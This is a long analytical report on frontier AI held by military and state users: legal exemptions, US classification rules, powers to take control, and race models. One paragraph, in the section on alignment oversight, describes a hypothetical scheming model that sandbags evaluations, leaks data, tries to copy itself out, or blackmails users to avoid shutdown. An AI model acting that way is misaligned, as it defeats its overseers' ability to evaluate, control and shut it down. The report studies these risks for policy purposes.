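# Frontier AI in Military and State Hands, and Alignment Oversight under Secrecy

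## The question and the terms it depends on

Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest general capability reached at a given time. The main developers in the United States are the private companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. In China, a group of private and partly private firms builds them. Armed forces and intelligence agencies buy access to these models. In June 2026, a US executive order set out a voluntary scheme for showing certain new models to the government before release. That same month, the government restricted who could use a model already on sale.

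This report examines two claims. The first is that tighter safety rules for civilian AI could leave defence agencies and their contractors as the only holders of frontier models. Laws on AI often contain a national security exemption, which takes military, defence or intelligence uses out of their scope. If a rule made it unlawful or too expensive to offer the most capable models to the public, but did not apply when an army ordered the same models, defence would be the only remaining market. The second claim is that secrecy would then disable alignment oversight. Alignment oversight means that people other than a model's builders check whether it is aligned and have some power to act on what they find.

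Either claim could be true without the other. An agency can run a model in secret while millions of civilians use a closely related one. If defence agencies became the only holders, they could still let cleared reviewers (outside experts with a security clearance) examine their secret work.

Some commentators think that safety warnings can lead the state to intervene even without strict rules. *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, argues that the leading laboratories presented themselves as responsible stewards of a dangerous technology and did not foresee that a government might agree about the danger but reject them as stewards. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* makes a similar point about Anthropic, arguing that a company that withholds a model as too dangerous for general release has already accepted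 the main premise of state control. Both are commentary, and the route they describe is plausible, but it is hard to know how much the companies' warnings influenced officials, as opposed to the models' military usefulness.

### Owning, controlling and holding

A government owns a developer when it holds the company's shares or assets, either fully through nationalization or partly through a minority stake. The Cairo Review notes that the Trump administration has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. This makes the government a part-owner of a strategic company but does not give it any frontier model.

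Control is the power to decide what a developer builds, what it releases and to whom. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that in June 2026 the US government issued a directive restricting access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, three days after its launch. Anthropic remained privately owned. The Cairo Review describes increasing degrees of control, starting with visibility (reporting, model evaluations, disclosure of computing clusters), then conditional permission for training runs and risky releases, and finally operational integration, with classified development streams and government priority on hardware. Growing control of this kind without ownership is usually called soft nationalization.

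A holder is any person or organization that has a model's weights or can run the model at full capability. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run and retrain it. Anthropic built a set of models called Claude Gov exclusively for US national security customers and restricted access to people who work in classified environments. The agencies that use Claude Gov hold models that the public does not, though they own no part of Anthropic. Anthropic is also a holder because it built the models.

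A customer that runs an AI model on its own machines may still not control how it behaves, because the developer can build in restrictions that make it refuse some tasks. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The majority relied on the company's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

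These definitions change what would count as proof that defence had become the sole holder. Somebody who uses a filtered public version does not hold the full model behind it, so a busy consumer market would not disprove the claim. A laboratory that sold only to the Pentagon would be a contractor, so the claim could come true without a change of ownership or a transfer of weights. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone with enough hardware is a holder, so defence cannot be the sole holder while open-weight models remain at the frontier.

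### What alignment oversight consists of

Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and legitimate users intend, even when nobody is watching it. The last condition is difficult because a model might behave well in tests and differently in use. Researchers call this scheming when the model is covertly pursuing its own aims. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) describes how a scheming model inside an agency might hide cyber or weapons-related capabilities during evaluation, leak confidential data to the press or to staff without a clearance, try to copy itself out of the system, or blackmail its users to avoid being shut down. Scheming would undermine the reliability and governability that the assurance frameworks of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are based on. Governability includes the user's ability to switch a system off.

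Alignment is a separate matter from permitted use. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was mainly about permitted use, specifically whether the military could use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A perfectly aligned model could carry out an unlawful surveillance programme exactly as its operators wished, and restricting a model to lawful programmes would not prevent a misaligned one from sabotaging them. People confuse the two partly because developers train limits on use into the model itself, so a customer may consider a refusal a malfunction when the developer considers it correct behaviour.

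In practice oversight takes several forms, and the people who carry it out need different things.

Testing before release requires the finished model, or a late version of it, and enough time to probe it properly. Testers do better if they can also run the model without the developer's safeguards and know what customers will use it for. In the United States, an executive order of June 2, 2026 calls on developers to share certain new models with the federal government up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to the law firm summary McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Sharing is voluntary, and the arrangement gives officials a chance to examine a model but no power to block its release. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* recommends that defence buyers run scheming evaluations, which look for warning signs in the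 model, and control evaluations, which check whether the safeguards around a model would hold if the model worked against them. It also suggests that agencies write acceptable failure rates into prototype contracts, so that they could refuse the production contract to a model that failed.

An outside auditor usually needs to know more about how a model was developed than a tester does, because the model's answers alone may not reveal an aim it acquired in training. Useful material includes training data, training records, the developer's internal test results and sometimes the weights.

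Incident reporting works only if someone notices a failure and is free to describe it to others who run the same model. A report is of little use without the model's version, the instructions it received and a log of what it did. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on the limits of national AI capability, proposes extending such reporting beyond security breaches to faults such as errors in medical diagnosis, and cites the AI Incident Database as an early example.

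Published research works more slowly. Independent researchers need enough detail about a method to repeat it and a comparable model to repeat it on. Without both, they could not have checked much of what is known about misalignment.

Whistleblowing is the fallback when the other channels fail. It requires an insider who understands what has gone wrong and can lawfully report it to someone who can act on it.

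Civilian oversight also works with limited access, because companies keep most weights and many training methods secret for commercial reasons. Scientists can start secrecy themselves. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) cites the view that physicists began the secrecy around nuclear research before any general or security officer did. Access to a classified programme should therefore be compared with the partial access that outsiders get to a commercial laboratory, rather than with full openness.

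### How classification works in the United States

Classified information is information that the law restricts to people with a security clearance and a need to know. The governing text is the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the supervisor of the system within the National Archives, still named as the source of the rules in *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* in 2026. The order sets three levels according to the damage that officials could reasonably expect from disclosure:

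| Level | Expected damage to national security |
|---|---|
| Confidential | damage |
| Secret | serious damage |
| Top Secret | exceptionally grave damage |

To see classified information, a person must have a favourable eligibility decision (the clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need for the particular information. An alignment researcher with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no right to look at a given model, even one classified at a lower level, unless the agency accepts that the researcher needs to.

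A few senior officials, including the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, may set up a special access programme for especially sensitive matters. They must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its classification level are not enough, and must keep the number of people with access reasonably small. For the most sensitive programmes, an agency head may even limit access for ISOO, the supervising office, to its Director alone.

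The order applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A model that a company trained with its own money seems to fall outside the order, though a version commissioned by an agency could be covered. The government can also classify what it learns about a private model. According to RUSI, the June 2026 executive order uses a classified threshold to determine which models qualify for early government review, so the test can be secret even when the model is public. The rule for nuclear weapons data is stricter. Under the Atomic Energy Act, such data are secret as soon as anyone creates them, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* treats the Act as a ready precedent for restricting sensitive AI research, within constitutional limits.

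Under the order, officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. This rule may not keep the record of a failed alignment test from being classified, because the order also allows officials to classify information on the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" that bear on national security, and such a record very likely contains some. People who already have authorized access may challenge a classification, and agencies must protect them from retribution. Outsiders cannot use that procedure, and would have trouble telling whether a record was classified for a legitimate reason or a convenient one.

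Agencies keep classified data on separate networks, some of them air-gapped (cut off from the public internet). On its ordinary commercial service, a developer can log requests, screen them with classifiers (smaller models that look for forbidden uses), suspend a customer and replace a faulty version overnight. On an air-gapped network, it may lose all of these abilities, and its staff need a clearance to read any logs. Google employees gave this reason for urging the company to refuse classified work. They wrote in a letter, reported by The Next Web, that Google could neither monitor nor limit the use of its tools on such networks.

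Anthropic said much the same to a federal appeals court in April 2026. It told the court that once the Pentagon deploys its models, Anthropic has no visibility into them, no technical means of controlling them and no "kill switch", as Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*. The company had an interest in saying so, because the government had accused it of being able to interfere with military operations. If the statement is accurate, Anthropic also cannot watch its models for misalignment where they may matter most. It added that the Pentagon can test models before deployment, which puts the burden of checking them on the Pentagon.

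A vendor can keep track of its model in some classified settings. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which the company runs and updates its own safeguards, with cleared engineers and alignment researchers involved. This is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders cannot confirm how the arrangement works day to day. Still, it shows that how much a vendor can see depends on how the parties build the system, not only on whether it is classified. ISOO conceded in a March 2026 notice on responsible use of classified information with AI that agencies often adopt AI faster than anyone can write guidance for it.

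### Why private companies build frontier models

The US government, by contrast, directed the development of nuclear weapons from the start, through the Manhattan Project, and has never authorized a private company to develop one. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares this with telecommunications, where private firms built the networks before governments regulated them and then demanded access for national security. It concludes that every dual-use technology that materially shifts state power comes under government authority in national security applications, whatever its origin. A rule this broad is hard to test. It also covers only applications, so a government can have the final say over military uses of a technology that private firms still own and sell.

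Cost is the usual explanation for why there are so few frontier developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimated that the largest training runs at the time used about 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and that a run could reach 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> by 2030. Training at that scale takes very large numbers of scarce chips, and the paper describes it as out of reach for almost any company in the world.

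Cost helps explain why few companies compete, but it is a weaker explanation for why governments stayed out, since a large state could find the money. Access to chips and talent probably matters more. By 2026, according to the Cairo Review, the leading American laboratories were embedded in cloud contracts, chip procurement, energy deals and the market for research staff. They also had commercial customers to help pay for it all. A government starting from nothing would have to compete with them for the same things. Taking over an existing laboratory would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law, and the researchers could leave. The same worry restrains Beijing, which has far more power over its companies but depends on elite engineers and on firms with enough freedom to experiment. Both governments have found it easier to buy access, though some writers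 now propose nationalization.

The US government has also quickly become more involved with the companies. In July 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) described private development with "very little government oversight". Less than a year later, a presidential order had called on developers to give the government voluntary early access, and officials had intervened in a commercial release.

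### What the different kinds of evidence can show

- Legal texts establish whom a rule binds and whom it exempts. They do not reveal how companies will respond to it.
- Formal models of competition between developers show what follows from given assumptions about incentives and information. Whether the assumptions fit real laboratories and agencies is a separate matter.
- Arguments about public and private ownership bring out what each arrangement would have to get right, but they rest more on judgement than on measurement.
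- Nuclear weapons and cryptography offer actual cases of safety review in secret. Neither is a close match for AI, in which private firms lead and a stolen copy works as well as the original.
- In audit experiments, researchers plant a known flaw in a model and see whether reviewers with a given level of access find it. They give the most direct evidence on what a reviewer must see, though a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than a natural one.
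- The events of 2025 and 2026 show what governments and companies did when their interests collided. Much of the account comes from court filings, company statements and unnamed officials, all with a stake in how the story reads.
- The record of bodies that oversee secret programmes shows how much cleared overseers have managed to see and to change. It leaves out whatever is still classified, and the worst failures may be among the missing cases.

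## What the law exempts, and how defence users could become the only holders

A national security exemption can cover a model, the company that develops it, or only certain uses of it. If the model or the company is exempt, a developer that sells only to the armed forces may have no duties to the regulator. If only the use is exempt, the developer keeps its duties for that model whoever buys it, and only the agency using it is exempt from the rules. Most of the texts below exempt uses, or products that serve only national security purposes.

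### The European texts

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the EU market. A general-purpose model, such as a frontier model, can perform many different tasks. A system is a product, such as a chatbot or a targeting tool, that runs on a model. The Act's *Article 2* exempts AI systems that companies or public bodies sell, supply or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".

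This exemption mentions only AI systems. Two later paragraphs of the same article, on scientific research and on testing before release, exempt both AI systems and AI models, so the drafters evidently included models when they meant to. On this reading, a developer that offers a frontier model in the EU keeps its duties as a model provider even if its customers include an army. This is less clear if the company supplies the model only to a defence ministry. The Act also leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, whatever kind of body they entrust with the work, and a government could claim that such a model falls under those powers.

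Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the law, deals with products that have both military and civilian customers. A company that sells a system for both purposes must make it comply with the Act, although an army's own use of the system stays outside the rules. If the police later take over a system that an army has been using, they must make sure it complies. A company therefore cannot escape the Act by adding a defence customer, because it would have to drop all its other customers too.

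The exemption may be wider than EU law permits. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou cites a 2020 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice limited the national security exception to purely governmental activity. The AI Act also exempts private suppliers, which arguably contradicts the ruling. Vogiatzoglou also expects that a company selling to both intelligence services and police forces would need two versions of its product, and doubts that a version built solely to avoid the Act would be profitable. That doubt probably applies more to small security products than to frontier models, because a developer can spread the cost of one training run over many versions.

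The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU. It binds states, which must apply it to their public authorities and to private companies acting for them. It does not cover national defence at all. A state may also exempt activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that they respect international law and democratic institutions. These exemptions depend on the activity, so they apply whichever models or developers are involved.

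The convention could hardly keep a model off the market in any case. It does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), and it is not yet in force. The Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

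### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk whenever they deploy a new model.

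SB 53 does not exempt defence contractors or military models. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, so a first sale to the Pentagon would require a public report, as a consumer launch would. Giving a model to an agency mainly for evaluation would not require one.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". Legislators added this exemption while revising the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A developer may redact parts of a report to protect national security, but must keep the full text for five years and explain the redaction as far as it safely can. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a contract forbade a company to reveal that a model existed, the company might not have to publish anything about that model, though it would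 still have to report on its other models.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It has much in common with SB 53 and likewise excludes lawful federal activity from what counts as catastrophic risk, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, only individuals and nongovernmental organizations can be frontier developers. A model that an agency trained itself would therefore fall outside the law, but a company that the agency paid to train the model would still be bound.

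The New York law also comes closer to a licence, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and contact people, and the developer does not have to show that its model is safe.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, describes Illinois's SB 315 as sharing requirements with the California and New York laws. That suggests SB 315 also binds developers whoever their customers are, though it does not settle how Illinois treats federal contracts.

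### Rules for federal agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards. These requirements do not apply to AI that is part of a national security system. Federal law defines such systems by their function. They include systems used for intelligence work, weapons or the command of military forces, but not those used for routine administration such as payroll.

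The exemption depends entirely on how a model is used. The same model could be subject to the memorandum when the Pentagon uses it to process payroll and exempt when an analyst uses it to study intercepted messages. The memorandum binds agencies and does not affect whether a developer may release a model.

| Text | Whom it binds | What it exempts | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies and users in the EU market | Systems solely for defence or national security, and military use of civilian systems | Yes, within the EU |
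| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | National defence, and national security if the state chooses | No |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Risks from lawful federal activity, and duties in strict conflict with a federal contract | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Private frontier developers | Risks from lawful federal activity, and agencies that train their own models | Only if a large developer fails to file its statement |
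| Memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Use in national security systems | No |

### One model followed through the route

The route from civilian rules to sole possession has five steps:

1. A rule blocks or delays the public release of a model.
2. The developer has already trained the model.
3. Exempt buyers may still use it.
4. The developer's revenue and staff shift towards those buyers.
5. Outside researchers lose access.

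Suppose an American company trains a model called Heron and sells it worldwide. The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, concludes that Heron poses a serious risk. Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The company withdraws Heron from the European market. Withdrawing a model does not delete its weights, so the first two steps are complete.

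A European defence ministry then asks a contractor to build an intelligence system on Heron for its use alone. The system fits the exemption in Article 2. The company's duties for the model itself are less certain, for the reasons given above, but if the ministry's interpretation prevails, the third step is also complete.

The fourth step fails because the company still sells Heron in the United States and Asia, and the ministry is a small customer by comparison. The fifth fails too, because researchers outside the EU can still study the model. Defence users might become the only lawful users of Heron in the EU, but not elsewhere.

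Under SB 53, Heron's case would stop at the first step, because California has no power to block the sale. The company would have to publish its risk assessments, and the state could fine it up to $1 million per violation for failing to do so. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the state as choosing transparency and disclosure over control or capability restrictions.

A stricter federal law could leave defence buyers as Heron's only customers. This would happen if Congress required a licence for public release but exempted sales to the Pentagon, and Heron failed the licensing test. Much of what happened next would depend on revenue. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion at the end of July 2026. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion in September. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI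 and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. For Anthropic, that maximum is about 0.3 percent of a year's revenue at the July 2026 rate.

Contracts of that size could not pay for Heron's successor. The Pentagon could afford much larger ones, because the US defence budget is about a trillion dollars a year, but Congress would have to move money from other programmes. Some researchers would probably leave for companies or countries where they could still release and publish their work.

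However, the company might not need defence revenue. It could sell the public weaker models that had passed the test and use the profits to train stronger ones that only the Pentagon could buy. Defence users and their contractors would then be the only holders of the most capable models, even if the fourth step never happened. I expect a strict licence would produce this two-tier market sooner than a purely military AI industry.

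 It would last only as long as no foreign developer or open-weight model caught up.

### Which rules would open the route

Defence users could become the only holders of a model if a rule can keep it from the public but does not apply equally to defence. Licences and release bans can have this effect if legislators exempt military buyers, or if they apply the rule only to "public release", which does not cover private delivery to an agency. A mandatory delay has the same effect for a limited time, since exempt buyers could use the model while everyone else waited.

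A cap on development, such as a limit on the computing power of a training run, would leave defence users with no stronger model to hold if it applied to everyone. If it exempted training for the armed forces, it could make defence users the only holders more directly than a licence could, because only defence contractors could build models above the cap. There would be no comparable civilian model for developers to sell or outside researchers to study.

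Disclosure rules, audits and incident reports do not make defence users the only holders of a model, because a developer that complies may release its model whatever the reports contain. The present state laws seem unlikely to make paperwork expensive enough to drive companies out of the civilian market, since their largest fine is $3 million, for a repeat violation in New York. Their weakness is that redactions and contract clauses could leave the public with little information about a model that the Pentagon also uses.

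### What the proposals of 2026 provide for military use

OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to be evaluated before public release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. The proposal is weaker than a licensing requirement, which serves OpenAI's interest in continuing to release models.

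The blueprint has no clause on military use. It requires an evaluation before public release, so a model sold only to an intelligence agency would probably not need one. A separate recommendation would narrow this gap by requiring federal agencies to ban frontier systems that lack a recognized safety evaluation from government-owned systems and devices, with no exception for the Pentagon. If Congress adopted both parts as written, a model built only for defence would still need an evaluation before an agency could use it.

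OpenAI also wants CAISI to have access to classified computers, which would help it examine such a model. But the company asks Congress to override state laws on the same risks. An override could remove SB 53's requirement that developers publish a report when they first sell a model to the Pentagon.

The executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing, according to The Cairo Review. By contrast, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The Cairo Review interprets the phrase as a sign of contingency planning rather than immediate policy.

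A proposal without a military exemption may still gain one before it becomes law. According to Verfassungsblog, the EU settled the AI Act's exemption in the final stage of negotiations, after a long dispute between member states and the Court of Justice over who decides on national security.

### Powers to take control directly

The US government could also intervene without a new safety law. Besides supply-chain rules, export controls and the secrecy rules for nuclear data, it has three older powers that it could use on an AI developer.

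#### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to make a company accept defence orders and fill them before others. It also allows officials to collect information from industry. The Cairo Review notes that the Biden administration used the act in a 2023 executive order to require developers of powerful models to report safety-test results and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

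A company that had to put defence orders first could still serve everyone else, so priority alone would not make the Pentagon the only holder. The president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without significant disruption. Weights are hard to describe as scarce when a copy costs almost nothing. The chips that run them fit that description better, and an order that diverted enough chips to defence could leave civilian users with slower service or none. The original Act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

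In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act to force the company to remove safeguards from Claude. It is uncertain whether the Act gives the Pentagon that power. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may reject an order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it did not supply a Claude without those safeguards, and the Pentagon could have replied that it was ordering an existing product on different terms. The dispute shifted to the supply-chain statute before a court had to decide the question.

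#### Invention secrecy orders

Defence agencies may review US patent applications. If they conclude that publication would harm national security, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the patent office to withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year in peacetime, and the office can renew it. Disobeying an order is a crime, and the invention's owner can claim compensation for damage caused by the order.

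The process starts with a patent application, and this is its main limit. Developers generally protect weights and training methods as trade secrets, and a company that never files gives the patent office nothing to restrict. If a developer did file, an order could keep a patentable training method out of the research literature, even one that alignment researchers needed to understand. The order would not transfer the model to the government. No order against a frontier developer is publicly known, but because the orders are secret, it is hard to confirm that none exists.

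#### Takings with compensation

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, so this protection probably extends to secret model weights. The president also needs legal authority for a seizure. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court struck down President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorized it.

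Buying out a leading developer at market value would probably cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Taking a copy of the weights and leaving the company in business might cost less, but the company would still hold the model, and so would any customer with full access to it. To make defence the sole holder, the government would also have to forbid the company to use or sell the model, and then compensate it for most of the value destroyed.

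No US administration has taken a frontier developer's assets in this way. In early June 2026, Trump expressed interest in public equity stakes in the leading laboratories, according to The Cairo Review. If the companies agreed to sell shares, the government would not need to take their assets, and the public could keep using their models.

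## Formal models of races, concentration and secrecy

If only defence users held frontier models, fewer organizations would probably compete at the frontier, and they would know less about each other's progress. In mathematical models of technology races, both factors affect the chance of a disaster. In the best-known of these models, both usually lower that chance.

### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

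The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.8 has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. The losing teams' precautions do not affect this risk.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, teams do not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

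The model has three information conditions:

- No information: teams know nobody's capability, including their own.
- Private information: each team knows only its own capability.
- Public information: every team knows every team's capability.

The winner's safety takes only a few steps to work out when there are two teams and information is public. Let Δ be the leader's lead in capability and *s* its safety level.

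1. To overtake the leader, the rival must choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ.
2. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff.
3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
4. The rival gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the safety level.

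Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety level is then 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 0.4. To win, the rival would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would give it a payoff of at most 0.3. It gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by letting the leader win, so it gains nothing by cutting safety. If enmity is 1, the same lead allows a safety level of only 0.3, and the risk rises to 0.7.

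### Fewer teams and less information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk over all the capabilities that teams might have. With an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make it more likely that someone is close behind the leader, so the leader can take fewer precautions without being overtaken. Information also affects risk, because teams skimp on safety when they know it will help them. If capabilities are public, a strong leader takes risks whenever the second team is close, whereas if they are private, only weak teams take large risks, and they seldom win.

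This contradicts the common view that competition and openness make a technology safer, and it could be used to argue for a secret defence monopoly. A newer model supports the part about the number of competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed.

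The original model has exceptions, however. When information is private and μ is high, more teams can lower the risk, because a weak team is then less likely to win. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent. When enmity and μ are both low, public information can be safer than private. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1 face a 42 percent risk if capabilities are public and 56 percent if they are private.

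Merging companies into national projects could also increase enmity. Suppose that five companies race with public information, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 2. The formula gives a risk of 45 percent. If they merged into two teams and nothing else changed, the risk would fall to 23 percent. But if the two teams belonged to hostile states with an enmity of 1, the risk would be 42 percent, and almost all the benefit of having fewer teams would disappear.

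### What later models change

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck and uses the term "decisiveness" for how reliably a higher score wins. In its formula, a team that leads by 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 65 percent at 6 and 99 percent at 50.

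When luck matters a lot, cutting safety does little to improve a team's chances, so teams take fewer risks. Luck also changes the effect of secrecy. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. They suggest that decisiveness is low early in a technology's development and rises as researchers learn what works. If so, secrecy about capability would be most harmful early on and might help near the end.

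Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm that having no information is never more dangerous than having private information. But secrecy cannot produce a race in which nobody has information, because an agency that hides its work from rivals still has a good idea of its own capability. The realistic choice is between private and public information, and which is more dangerous depends on decisiveness, which nobody has measured for AI.

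They also give historical examples in both directions. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about mass-producing long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly in response, and by 1961 it had 40 such missiles while the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without starting a race with its rivals. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, since many other things also influenced what these governments did.

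The risk also depends on the size of the gap between competitors. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a risky technology early or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate or the lagging state is weak, that state waits, and the risk rises as it catches up. If enmity is high and the lagging state is fairly capable, it gambles on deploying early, and the risk falls as it catches up. A government that used secrecy to protect a modest lead could therefore make a hostile rival more reckless. The paper also finds that making a technology somewhat safer can fail to reduce the overall risk, or even increase it, because states become more willing to deploy the technology.

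*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some experimental support to the idea that being behind encourages risk. Pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. These results come from exploratory analyses, and unsafe choices endangered only the participant who made them, whereas the race models assume a shared disaster.

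Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a less favourable conclusion about secrecy. In their model, two firms can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, the only stable outcome of the kind they study is for the firms to keep pace with safety research. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible.

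Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them. A firm that breaks the pace can build a larger lead before its rival notices, so restraint is harder to maintain. In Armstrong and colleagues' original model, information can only help teams compete, mainly because the teams choose their safety level once. Information also lets Fudenberg and Koh's firms cooperate, because they can respond to each other. Armstrong and colleagues had already noted in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

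These models cannot be used to estimate the real chance of an AI disaster, or to show whether a defence monopoly would raise or lower it. Nobody knows what a lead of 0.3 would mean for actual laboratories, or how to measure the enmity between the United States and China on a scale from 0 to 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the original model assumes a disaster harms every team equally. A faulty military AI system might mainly harm the country using it, which would give that country a stronger reason to be careful. The models also assume that safety work only slows a team down, though an army may find an unreliable system less useful.

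### The Manhattan Trap

The models above take the race as given. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, ask whether a state should enter one at all. They consider proposals for a US project, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to build artificial superintelligence before China does. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions behind these proposals. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed rivals. The other is that states are rational, want above all to survive, and understand what superintelligence could do.

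If both assumptions are true, they argue, the project would bring about the dangers that it is supposed to prevent:

- **War:** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to attack the project's data centres before it succeeds. It might instead steal the model's weights, and then the project would have helped the rival.
- **Loss of control:** A decisive advantage probably requires capabilities to improve very quickly, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system.
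- **Concentration of power:** The few people in charge of a system that could defeat foreign armies would also have overwhelming power at home, which would make a coup easier.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason why speed makes loss of control more likely. If developers replace each generation of AI twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use that generation for safety research.

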